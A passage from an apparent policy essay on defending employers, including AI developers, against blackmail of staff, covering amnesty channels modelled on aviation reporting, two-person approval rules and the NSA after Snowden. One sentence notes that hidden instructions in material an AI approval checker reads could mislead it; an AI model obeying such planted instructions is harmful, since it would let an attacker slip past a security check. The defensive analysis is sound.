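Claims that the stolen records were used for ordinary crime have held up less well. In 2018 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas in a loan fraud and linked the victims' details to the OPM theft, but it later backed away from the link because the data could have come from elsewhere. No publicly known case shows anyone using the OPM records for blackmail. That is somewhat reassuring, but successful blackmail would stay hidden, and people who refused might have reported it only in classified channels. Although debts get paid and affairs lose their force, as Hyams found, the records also contain fingerprints and family ties, which remain useful for decades.

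An employer could record only that an employee disclosed a matter, that a named officer judged it acceptable, and whether the family knows. Even that last item would interest a thief, so the employer might store it separately and let very few people read it. But thin records lead to bad decisions. Hyams reopened the scientist's case because the investigator's summary was too vague to show whether the affair mattered, and an applicant who appeals also needs the facts on record. One compromise is to keep the full account until the decision and any appeal are over, then delete everything except the outcome. The employee might have to repeat the details if a new question arose, but the story would not sit on a server for thirty years.

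The number of readers matters as much as the amount of text. DCSA now wants AI to help with investigations, and *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who hopes AI will make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a person. Faster investigations would spare applicants some of the scientist's long wait. But software would also read the most sensitive personal files the government holds, so the agency would have to control what that software can open, keep and send as strictly as it controls its investigators.

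## Amnesty for people who report blackmail

A person who reports blackmail usually has to confess to something, such as an affair, a debt, an old crime, or having already sent the blackmailer a file. An amnesty channel limits in advance the consequences they will face for that confession. Employers also make several weaker promises that sound similar, and an employee who mistakes one of them for amnesty may reveal more than is safe.

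Anonymity means that nobody, including the recipient, learns who made the report. Confidentiality means that the recipient knows the reporter's name but agrees not to share it. Protection from retaliation bars an employer from punishing someone for reporting, and most whistleblower laws, including the new ones for AI companies, work this way. Amnesty limits the punishment for whatever the report reveals about the reporter. Suppose an engineer reports that someone is blackmailing her over drug use. A company that promises only not to retaliate can still dismiss her for the drug use, though not for calling the hotline. If she calls anonymously, the company can't dismiss her for either, but it also can't protect her account, because it doesn't know who she is.

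### How pilots report their mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can fine pilots and suspend their licences. In April 1975 it began asking them to report their own mistakes so that others could learn from them. Reports at first went to the FAA, which promised on an early form not to discipline people for incidents they reported within five days. In an account by the pilots' association AOPA, Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system, recalled that the pilots' union objected to the FAA receiving the reports. The union proposed NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

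The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A pilot fills in a form that includes a strip with their name and contact details. NASA staff screen the report, contact the pilot if something is unclear, stamp the strip with the date and send it back without keeping a copy. They delete anything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report before they share it. NASA does not let the people who analyze the reports work for the FAA or an airline. The FAA has agreed not to ask for names, and a federal regulation stops it from using the reports to punish anyone. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

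The amnesty matters when the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. The pilot can then produce the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified
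- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names attached. It asks people not to send such reports to ASRS. The FAA does not explain these exclusions in its circular, but they probably exist because accident investigators need to question people they can identify, and because a waiver for crimes would let a drug smuggler protect himself by filing a form.

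The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, although aviation groups warned Congress that this would harm safety. Pilots kept reporting, and NASA has received well over a million reports. A partial promise of amnesty may therefore be enough if people trust whoever receives the report.

Some of these features would work for blackmail and others would not.

| Feature of ASRS | Use in a blackmail channel |
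|---|---|
| NASA receives the reports, and the FAA punishes | Keep: the recipient should have no say over discipline or promotion |
| The reporter gets a dated receipt | Keep: it proves who came forward, and when |
| NASA deletes all names | Drop: responders must know whose access is at risk |
| Reports may arrive up to ten days later | Change: a blackmailer may set a deadline of hours |
| The waiver covers only inadvertent violations | Change: giving in to a threat is a deliberate act |
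| Crimes go to prosecutors with names | Change: blackmail is itself a crime, so every report would qualify |

A pilot's mistake is usually over by the time NASA reads about it, so NASA can discard the pilot's name. But a blackmail threat continues after the report, and someone has to know who the employee is to restrict an account, preserve messages and perhaps call the police that day. The embarrassing material can still stay with one adviser, separate from the details of the threat.

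### When honesty can end a career

Pilots have much less protection when they report illness than when they report mistakes, because a doctor's finding can ground them. William Hoffman and six other physicians surveyed 3,765 US pilots, and 56.1% reported having avoided health care. The main reason was fear of losing their medical certificate, according to *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023) by ALPA, the airline pilots' union. ALPA cautions that the sample included military, corporate and private pilots, so the figure does not describe airline pilots in particular. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* covers 264 military pilots who answered an internet survey between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 72% had avoided care, and about a third had flown with a new symptom that they thought needed a medical evaluation. Neither survey used a random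 sample, and pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) analysed anonymous survey answers from 1,220 members of France's main pilots' union. Of these, 28.3% had not wanted to tell the examining doctor about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. But 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers. Only 15.4% said they would not, and the rest did not answer. Some who said they would report symptoms might still keep quiet when the time came.

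In the same survey, 83 of the 122 pilots who answered and whose questionnaire scores indicated an anxiety disorder had withheld symptoms (68%), compared with 184 of the 693 with no sign of anxiety (27%). Some of that gap is unavoidable, since healthy pilots have less to withhold. But it means that a system that punishes disclosure loses the most important reports.

An aviation regulator can't promise pilots that illness will have no consequences. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden severe depression from his airline deliberately crashed his aircraft, killing everyone on board. Sometimes an ill pilot has to stop flying, and an engineer who is being blackmailed may likewise have to lose access to model weights for a while. But the employer can decide whether the person also loses pay, rank and the prospect of returning.

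Security clearances have the opposite problem, because people fear a punishment that is rarely imposed. DCSA (2024) counted 7,707,459 clearance actions, of which 142,336 involved psychological issues. The agency refused or revoked 178 clearances on psychological grounds alone, about one in 800 of the cases with such issues. Another 1,165 people who had both psychological issues and other problems were refused a clearance or lost one. No one was refused a clearance solely for having sought care.

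Yet DCSA itself says clearance holders are afraid to seek care. Leidos, a defence contractor, commissioned research that included a survey of 300 people interested in jobs requiring a clearance, according to FEDagent's *Stigmas Still Exist Around Mental Health and Security Clearance Process*. Defense One (2023) reported that four-fifths of respondents thought seeking mental health care should count in an applicant's favour, but that many did not trust how the clearance process would judge what they disclosed.

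The fear has some basis. A clearance lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs notes that appeals overturn most of the preliminary refusals he sees on psychological grounds. The count of final refusals therefore leaves out people who kept their clearance only after months of worry and legal fees, as well as anyone who hid a condition or never applied. Still, the fear exceeds the risk, which suggests that leniency does little good if employees don't know about it.

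People who report blackmail have more reason to be afraid. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer, writes for ClearanceJobs that a clearance holder who faces a blackmail attempt may be judged a security risk however he responds. Going to the police gives him an argument for keeping his clearance, but it may not outweigh the secret itself. If the secret is a crime, going to the police may also mean giving up his right to stay silent. Bigley still advises contacting them at once in most cases, because the demands tend to grow. He adds that most security briefings cover blackmail briefly or not at all. SEAD 3 requires clearance holders to report blackmail attempts, but these briefings leave them with little idea of what will happen if they do.

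### Soldiers in South Carolina's prison scheme

Between 2015 and 2018, inmates of South Carolina prisons used smuggled phones to extort money from US service members. They posed as young women on dating sites and exchanged nude pictures with the men. Then they posed as the woman's father, claimed she was under age and threatened the men with arrest or a dishonourable discharge. Some pretended to be police officers, according to Task & Purpose's *South Carolina Inmates Scammed Service Members Out Of Half A Million*.

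Navy investigators counted 442 victims and losses of more than $560,000, according to Army Times' *Prisoners steal more than $500K from troops through dating app sextortion ring* (2018). In *South Carolina Inmate Sentenced to Federal Prison* (May 2021), the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of South Carolina, gave lower figures of more than 300 victims and $350,000, and said that several victims had killed themselves.

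The average victim lost about $1,270, according to the Navy. That was a small loss compared with a criminal conviction, so paying may have seemed the safer choice. A victim could have gone to his commander, to military investigators or to the civilian police. But he would have believed he was confessing to possessing sexual images of a child, to people who could arrest him. The girl and her father in this scheme did not exist, and investigators could have checked that, but the victim had no safe way to find out before he confessed.

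He needed someone who could hear the story in confidence and help him check it. Military defence lawyers and chaplains can do this, and an employer's amnesty channel could too if callers spoke first to an independent lawyer. The suicides are a reason to have a counsellor on call as well, since the caller may be in more danger than the systems are.

The inmates demanded money from 442 men in the armed forces. If they had demanded passwords or documents instead, the pressure would have been just as strong, and the men would have had the same reasons to hide it.

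### William Wragg at Westminster

In April 2024 William Wragg, a Conservative member of the British Parliament, told *The Times* that he had given colleagues' phone numbers to a man he met on the dating app Grindr. Wragg had sent the man intimate pictures and said he was frightened because the man had compromising material on him. Politicians, party staff and journalists had received flirtatious messages, some with explicit images, from strangers calling themselves Charlie or Abi. Within days of the interview, Wragg apologised, resigned as chair of a House of Commons committee and left the Conservative group in Parliament.

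Wragg had committed no crime by sending the pictures, so he did not at first need amnesty from prosecutors. He could have told the police, who could have investigated the blackmail, and English courts often keep blackmail victims' names out of the press. He could also have told Parliament's security staff, who could have warned his colleagues. His party's whips, who manage discipline among its MPs, were a third option but a poor one, because they influence MPs' careers and trade in information about them. Wragg had particular reason to distrust them because in January 2022 he had publicly accused government whips of conduct towards rebel MPs that appeared to amount to blackmail.

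Once he had handed over the numbers, reporting became harder because he would also have had to admit betraying his colleagues. An early promise to treat that as a mistake made under pressure might have led him to report soon enough for others to ignore the messages. But nobody could have promised that he would keep his position, because an MP depends on his party, colleagues and voters, and a promise from the security staff would not have bound them.

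Luke Evans, another Conservative MP, said he had received an explicit message and reported it to the police and the chief whip. He had given the sender nothing, so he had little to confess. Reporting is often easiest for the people over whom a blackmailer has least leverage, so a count of reports may make a reporting channel look more effective than it is.

### When the response reveals the report

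A company's response to a confidential report can still expose the person who made it. If a company locks an account only after its owner reports a threat, the blackmailer can treat the lock as proof of a report. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a monitor knows about an agent's possible wrongdoing and reports to a principal who wants to stop it. The agent cannot see what the monitor reports but can see whether the principal intervenes, and threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal does.

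If the principal intervenes after every report and at no other time, the agent's threat of retaliation applies only to monitors who report. When the threat works, the monitor stays silent, the principal does nothing and the agent never has to retaliate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them. The principal has to weaken the link between reports and intervention by sometimes not intervening after a report and sometimes intervening without one.

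In blackmail, the company is the principal, the blackmailer is the agent and the employee is the monitor. Suppose the blackmailer threatens to publish the secret if the company locks the account. Publication would do the employee 100 units of harm, and the help that comes with reporting is worth 50 units to the employee, whether or not the company locks the account. Assume for now that the blackmailer always carries out the threat.

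| | Locks only after reports | Some unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lock after a report | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of a lock without a report | 0% | 20% |
| Expected harm from publication if the employee reports | 100 | 60 |
| Expected harm from publication if the employee is silent | 0 | 20 |
| Extra harm from reporting, against help worth 50 | 100: stay silent | 40: report |

Unpredictability also means the blackmailer loses leverage when he carries out his threat. Suppose 100 employees are under threat and 10 report it. Under the second policy, the company locks the accounts of 6 people who reported and 18 who did not. If the blackmailer publishes after every lock, he punishes the 6 reporters but loses his hold over 18 people who stayed silent. If he holds back, reporting becomes even safer.

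Silent employees now face an expected harm of 20 that they did not face before. Locking a fifth of a company's accounts would also disrupt work, and the company can't leave 40% of blackmail reports unanswered. To reduce these problems, it can always respond to a report with steps the blackmailer can't see, such as watching the account closely or quietly requiring a second approval for its exports. It can then time the visible steps to coincide with routine password changes, access reviews and job rotations that affect many people. The more of these routine measures a company already takes, the less any one of them reveals.

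The model fits some blackmailers better than others. A foreign intelligence service that has spent a year on one engineer would lose a lot by publishing too soon. A criminal with hundreds of victims loses little, and may publish or move on whatever the company does. Even so, the model gives a company reason to doubt that few hotline reports mean few threats, because victims could be too afraid to report.

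A different problem arises when the employee accuses a colleague of being the blackmailer. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model victims who must decide whether to report an abuser. When the punishment is large relative to what the abuser gains, victims have more reason to report if they expect others to report too. Their reports then depend on those expectations and can become almost uninformative about whether the abuse occurred. Reducing the punishment is one of the remedies they propose. For a blackmail channel, this suggests that a single accusation should first lead to a temporary restriction on the accused colleague's access, and dismissal should wait for evidence.

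### Who can grant immunity

A private employer can promise not to dismiss or demote someone, but it cannot promise them immunity from prosecution. In the United States, prosecutors can agree not to bring charges, or they can ask a court to order the person to testify, in which case neither the testimony nor evidence derived from it can be used against them. The Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that this second form of protection is enough to compel testimony, even though prosecutors can still charge the witness using evidence from an independent source. A deal with federal prosecutors does not normally stop a state from bringing its own charges. In England and Wales, a 2005 statute lets the Director of Public Prosecutions and certain other prosecutors issue written immunity notices.

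Employees can't rely on the company's lawyers to keep what they say confidential. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' confidential conversations with company lawyers, but the protection belongs to the company. If the company later cooperates with prosecutors, it can hand over what the employee said. An employee with a possible crime to disclose therefore needs a separate lawyer before telling the company anything, and a company that wants reports should pay for one.

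Under *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), prosecutors can't use statements that a public employee made to their employer under threat of being fired for staying silent. Staff at a private AI developer or power company generally have no such protection. If they hold security clearances, their employer's promise of amnesty also doesn't bind the government officials who decide whether they keep them.

ASRS avoids this problem because the FAA, which can punish pilots, made the promise itself. NASA could not have waived an FAA suspension. A developer could try to negotiate a similar written policy with prosecutors and the security services before any case arises. Prosecutors would probably refuse a blanket promise, but they might agree to name a contact and to treat prompt reporting as a strong reason not to charge. Without such a policy, the employer should tell staff that its promise covers only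 their jobs, because an employee who discovers this after confessing will warn everyone else.

### Whether amnesty invites misconduct

An amnesty reduces the punishment for wrongdoing, so some people may do more of it, but this is unlikely for most of the secrets blackmailers use. Few people would start an affair because their employer has promised leniency if someone later blackmails them over it. In aviation, many people file ASRS reports without needing the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42% of the reports have nothing to do with broken rules. The waiver could still make some people careless, but the FAA limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and people with a recent record of violations.

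The risk of abuse is more serious when amnesty covers what people do after the threat. An employee could sell a file, hear that investigators are looking for the leak and then claim that a blackmailer forced him. An employer can guard against this by refusing amnesty for anything it has already begun to investigate, asking for evidence of the threat and making the employee hand over any payment. Guideline E of the clearance rules already makes a similar distinction between early and late corrections.

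Excluding all compliance from the amnesty would be worse, as the earlier hypothetical figures show. After one act of compliance, the harm of exposure had risen from 100 to 150, and the target's expected loss from complying again was 60. Suppose the extra 50 is the employer's reaction to that first act. If the amnesty covers only the original secret and cuts its penalty to 10, the target still faces a total penalty of 60. The loss from reporting is then 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88, so the target complies again. If the amnesty also covers the first act and brings the total penalty down to 25, the loss from reporting falls to 53, and reporting becomes the better choice.

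A strict deadline has the same defect. Someone who misses it by a day no longer has a reason to come forward, so the blackmailer keeps control of them. The employer can encourage prompt reporting by increasing the penalty gradually with delay, as long as reporting late is always better for the person than continuing to obey the blackmailer.

Some secrets involve a victim. If a manager reports that someone is blackmailing him because he assaulted a colleague, the employer has no right to forgive the assault on the colleague's behalf. It can protect his access, give him a fair hearing and count the report in his favor, but it can't promise to keep the assault secret or leave it unpunished. So the amnesty won't reach some people over whom blackmailers have a lot of leverage, and measures that don't depend on those people coming forward have to cover that risk.

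### Terms for a workable amnesty

The terms below are inferences from the aviation rules, the surveys and the blackmail cases, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

| What the employee reports | What the employer could promise |
|---|---|
| A threat over something lawful and private | No penalty, and no record of the details in the personnel file |
| A threat over a breach of company rules that harmed nobody else | A fixed maximum penalty, short of dismissal |
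| A small act of compliance, before any investigation | The employee keeps a job at the company, though perhaps with less access |
| Serious compliance, such as copying model weights | No guaranteed job, but legal help and a written account of the cooperation for prosecutors |
| A secret that involves harm to another person | Protection from the blackmailer and a fair process, without amnesty for the harm |

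A small team outside the management line should receive the reports. It should be able to restrict access at any hour but have no power over pay or promotion. The same team could take warnings from AI agents that find a threat in the mail they read. A company with twenty employees can't keep such a team independent of management, so it would do better to share an outside service with other companies.

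The employee should be able to speak to an independent lawyer before giving their name. Once they give it, the team should act within hours, issue a dated receipt and tell them what it will do and who will know about the report. If the employee has to give up access, they should keep their salary and grade, and the employer should set a date to review the restriction. Otherwise losing access will feel like the punishment the amnesty was meant to remove.

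The promise should be a written contract term that a new chief executive can't withdraw from people who have already relied on it. Staff also need evidence that the employer keeps it. DCSA handles millions of cases, so it can publish how few people it refuses. A single AI developer might have two blackmail reports in a year, and publishing what happened to each could reveal who made them. Several companies could instead pool their figures over a few years and let an outside auditor confirm how many people who reported blackmail kept their jobs.

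## Two-person rules

A two-person rule requires a second person to take part in any sensitive action. Unlike an amnesty, which protects an employer only if a blackmailed employee comes forward, it also works when the employee stays silent and gives in. Armed forces have long used two-person rules to guard nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys, and software companies apply them to code changes and administrators' commands.

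### Nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *two-person control* in its glossary as constant surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people. Each must know the security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard who doesn't know how a missile is wired, for example, could watch a technician sabotage it without noticing.

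The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) turns this into a checklist. A commander authorises each member of the team, and a supervisor verifies that the person:

- holds a certificate from the programme that screens people for nuclear duties
- knows the safety requirements of the task
- can promptly detect a wrong act
- has completed the training, which includes a closed-book test with a pass mark of 80%
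- has an assignment to do this particular task

Everyone repeats the training every 15 months, and two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team. Team members must step in at once to stop a wrong act and report any deviation from the rule.

The team works in a "no-lone zone", an area where nobody may be alone with the weapon. Members normally keep each other in view, but the Air Force allows one of them to go briefly out of sight if constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with something.

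Physical barriers help enforce two-person rules. During certain maintenance, two combination locks secure the entrance, and no team member may know both combinations. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

Armed forces similarly protect cryptographic keys, the secret values that scramble and unscramble messages. *Two-Person Integrity*, a military training text, requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles key material. It also requires two locks on the container, with nobody holding both combinations. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC)* applies the rule to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013) writes in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*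 that the Navy adopted the rule for keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold some to the Soviet Union.

### The software versions

In software, the second person usually approves an action from another desk, often hours later. The most common form is code review, in which a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change line by line before it enters the product. The approval has to apply to the exact text the colleague read, so the system should cancel the approval if the programmer edits anything afterwards.

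Administrators' actions can require approval too. An administrator who wants to export a database submits a request, a colleague approves it, and the system allows that one action for a limited time. NHIMG, a site about the security of accounts that software uses, lists exporting keys, issuing credentials and giving an account more privileges among the typical cases. The approver needs to see the actual command, because a description such as "routine maintenance" could cover almost anything. Some AI developers have similar two-party controls on access to model weights.

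A company can also split a cryptographic key so that any k of n holders can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The company chooses a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Two points determine the line, so any two holders can find where it crosses the axis and recover the 7. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any number, so one holder cannot work out the key. A parabola requires three holders, and in general a polynomial of degree k − 1 requires k. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

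Key splitting has an advantage over an approval system, which is software that some administrator can change. But when the holders combine their shares, they rebuild the whole key on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and use it without them. Newer methods avoid this by having each holder compute part of a signature on their own device, so nobody ever assembles the key.

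### How many people can approve

Suppose a blackmailer could coerce each authorised person with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If an action needs the approval of two specific people, the chance that he can coerce both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

Most organisations authorise more than two people, so a blackmailer can choose whom to target. If there are 20 authorised people and he has an independent 5% chance of being able to coerce each one, the probability that he can coerce none of them is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. He can therefore coerce at least one with probability 0.64. The probability is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.38 for exactly one and 0.26 for two or more.

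| Authorised people | At least one coercible | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.0025 | – |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.075 |

A company that lets any two of 20 people approve an export is slightly more exposed (0.26) than one that lets any of five people act alone (0.23). Requiring a third approval from the same 20 people lowers the figure to 0.075, while keeping two approvals but cutting the pool to five lowers it to 0.023. The size of the pool therefore matters as much as the second signature, but organisations tend to advertise the signature and let the pool grow.

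Pools of authorised people grow because some members are asleep, ill or on holiday at any given time. If each person is out of reach a fifth of the time, a named pair is available together 64% of the time, while at least two people in a pool of five are available 99.3% of the time. Expanding the pool from five to 20 people adds less than one percentage point of availability but makes the blackmailer's chance of success about 12 times higher.

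Another weakness of a named pair is that either member can block an action. A blackmailer who wants to keep a stolen password working needs to coerce only one of the two, and the chance of coercing at least one is nearly 0.10. One person should therefore be able to take steps that only reduce access, such as locking an account. Shutting down a power grid should still require two people, because the shutdown itself causes harm.

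The figures for larger pools assume that the coerced employee can choose who gives the second approval. If the system picks the approver at random and two of 20 people are coerced, a request from one has a 1 in 19 chance of going to the other. The blackmailer's overall chance of success on one attempt falls from 0.26 to about 0.02 with 20 people, and from 0.023 to 0.006 with five. Random selection works only if an employee cannot cancel a request and resubmit it until the system picks a coerced colleague.

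The calculation so far also assumes that the blackmailer can approach everyone without anybody reporting him. Suppose instead that 30% of the people he fails to coerce report the approach, and that the first report ends the operation. Each approach then succeeds with probability 0.05 and produces a report with probability 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. He coerces one person before the first report with probability 0.05 / 0.335 = 0.15, and two with probability 0.15², or about 0.02. For the pool of 20, a working amnesty channel therefore reduces his chance of coercing two people from 0.26 to about 0.02 without any change to the approval system. A two-person rule gives colleagues more time to report, because the blackmailer has to make more approaches.

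### When one secret exposes both people

Multiplying 0.05 by 0.05 gives the chance that both people can be coerced only if one person's vulnerability is independent of the other's. Two colleagues who are hiding an affair with each other share a secret, so whoever can coerce one can probably coerce both. The chance that both are coercible is then close to 0.05, which is 20 times 0.0025. More generally, if each person is coercible with probability p, the chance that both are is p² + r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the figure, from 0.0025 to 0.0073.

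A stolen database can expose two people to the same blackmailer even if they have never met. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the blackmailer has a copy of the staff's private messages. He can coerce each person with probability 0.32 if he has it and 0.02 if he doesn't, so the average is still 0.05. His chance of coercing both members of a pair is 0.1 × 0.32² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.011, about four times what it would be if the two risks were independent. If he has the messages and can choose among five people, he can coerce at least two with probability 0.51. Fewer people will report him, too, because he already knows whom not to approach. The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management created this problem on a much larger scale.

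Friendship can defeat a two-person rule without the blackmailer having to threaten the second person. Someone under pressure may ask a friend to approve a request as a favour, and the friend may do it out of pity or without asking why. Walker, whose case led the Navy to adopt its rule, recruited a close friend, his brother and his son into his spy ring. They spied for money rather than under threat, but pairing any of them with Walker would have protected very little.

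Organisations can also count approvals as separate when one party controls them all. In March 2022 thieves took more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin network, where a transfer needed signatures from five of nine computers. One company ran four of the nine and could still get a signature from a fifth through access left over from a temporary arrangement. The thieves got all five signatures by hacking that company. A blackmailer with a hold over the right administrator there could have had the same opportunity.

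An employer can make it less likely that both approvers are open to blackmail at once by drawing them from different teams and offices and by rotating the pairs. It should not try to find out which of its staff share secrets, because that would create a database that blackmailers could use. The employer's own policies matter more, because employees who hide the same punishable conduct all have the same reason to give in.

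### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. He acted from conviction, but a blackmailed administrator could have used the same access. On 18 June General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had similar access in parts of the network. The Washington Times (2013) reported that most were contractors. According to The Daily Dot, the military had already adopted a two-person rule after Chelsea Manning copied files for WikiLeaks.

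Within days Alexander promised a two-person rule for his administrators. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quoted a press report that the rule would require a second check on every attempt to access sensitive information, and objected that this would mainly obstruct future whistleblowers. The objection has some force, because a rule that stops a coerced employee from copying files alone also stops one who wants to expose wrongdoing.

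In July, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) described the rule as requiring two administrators to work simultaneously to reach key information. NSA director Keith Alexander also said that the agency now locked its server rooms, admitted people only in pairs, and had some 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier judged the rule effective but expensive, and easy to introduce while the agency worked out what else to do.

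Congress later ordered an audit, which became the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had adopted after the leak. They found two effectively in place, two partly in place and three ineffective. Two-person access was one of the two partly in place. The audited measure covered entry to data centres and machine rooms, not every attempt to access sensitive information, so it would not stop an administrator who logged in from a desk. The public version of the audit is heavily redacted, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) noted, and does not show how far the NSA applied a two-person check to remote access.

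The auditors visited four sites and found that staff authorised entry to the rooms consistently. But at three of the sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they saw server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked inside. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside the rooms. Two people might enter together and then do separate jobs next to open racks, whereas in a nuclear no-lone zone the second person watches the work until the weapon is secure.

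The agency also did not know the size of its pool. Before the leak, it had counted administrators and other users with special powers on a manual spreadsheet, which officials could no longer produce. It removed those powers from some users and made them reapply, and the number of privileged users then rose. The NSA also did not know how many people were allowed to move data on removable media, because its list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. That number grew too after the agency made everyone reapply. Without these counts, nobody could have calculated the table above for the NSA.

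In June 2015 the NSA told Congress it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency had reported some as complete when they were only partly done, and had written some of the supporting reports afterwards. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress quickly and that no single measure could remove every threat. It conceded that its approach had been "tactical and reactionary" because of the urgency. The auditors agreed that some risk would always remain but did not change their findings.

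The NSA's inspector general said that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person access in data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). Defense One (2019) and Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, reported the same shortcoming. These later reports seem to repeat one open recommendation, so they do not show how many rooms lacked the control or whether the number was falling. Even so, the NSA had not finished after about eight years, despite a large budget, the recent Snowden leaks and a direct order from its director. A smaller organisation should probably start by requiring two people only for a few actions where it can enforce this.

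### How the second check fails

The figure of 0.0025 for a named pair assumes that an honest approver notices every bad request. If one of the two always submits the request and the other, when honest, catches only half of the bad ones, the chance that a blackmailer succeeds is 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.026, about ten times higher. Nearly all of this risk comes from inattention, since the approver is far more likely to miss a bad request than to be under threat too. If the approver never reads the requests, the chance returns to 0.05, the same as without the rule.

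Approvers stop reading requests when almost all of them are legitimate and a refusal annoys a colleague. A company can reduce the number of requests by not requiring approval for harmless actions. It can also plant an occasional bad request to see who catches it, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners check. An AI system could read every request and has no private life to expose. But hidden instructions in the material it reads might mislead it, and whoever configures it can change what it looks for, so it makes more sense as an extra check than as a replacement for either person.

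An attentive approver can still be deceived. According to an NSA memo that NBC News reported on in February 2014, a civilian employee typed his password at Snowden's terminal at Snowden's request, and Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose transfers needed several signatures. They altered the web page the signers used, so the signers saw a routine transfer while their devices signed a different one. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Approvers therefore need to check a request on a device the requester does not control, and they should never type a password on someone else's machine.

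Emergencies create another gap. Most organisations let one person bypass the rule when a system fails at night and nobody else answers, so a coerced employee can get around it by claiming an emergency. The Air Force allows deviations when there is an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security, but it does not count exercises as emergencies, and deviations must be reported to a safety office. In software, an emergency override can alert several people at once, expire within the hour and trigger a review the next morning. But a review helps only if someone can undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file. Nobody can recall secret material once it has been copied, so exporting it should have no one-person override.

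If one administrator of the approval system can lower the requirement from two approvals to one, add a fake approver or restore an old backup elsewhere, a blackmailer needs to coerce only that person. Changes to the rule should therefore also require two people, and a separate team should keep the logs. The Air Force similarly bars the people who store and account for tamper seals from installing them, and it doesn't let a guard at the entrance count as the second person for somebody inside.

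A rule that is too burdensome can also give blackmailers leverage. Staff who need five approvals in a morning start sharing passwords, and each then has a breach to hide from the employer. A company that discovers this would do better to simplify the rule and forgive past breaches than to dismiss people.

Some decisions involve only one person. A chief executive may be able to decide alone, and a night shift in a control room or a small software project may have only one qualified person.

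### What one person is still worth

A two-person rule makes each employee a less valuable target for blackmail, but it doesn't reduce the leverage over them, because people would react to the secret in the same way. Suppose a stolen file is worth 1,000 to a blackmailer and an operation against one employee costs 100. If the employee can copy the file alone, the operation is profitable. If a second person must approve the copy and lets through only one in 20 bad requests, the expected gain falls to 50 and the operation loses money. A foreign state that values the file at 10,000 would still expect to gain 500, so the rule deters criminals more easily than governments.

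The rule deters a blackmailer only if he knows about it. A company that keeps the rule secret may still protect the file, but its employees will go on receiving threats, and the blackmailer may not believe an employee who says he cannot deliver it alone. It makes sense to publish that exports need two people but keep the approvers' names private.

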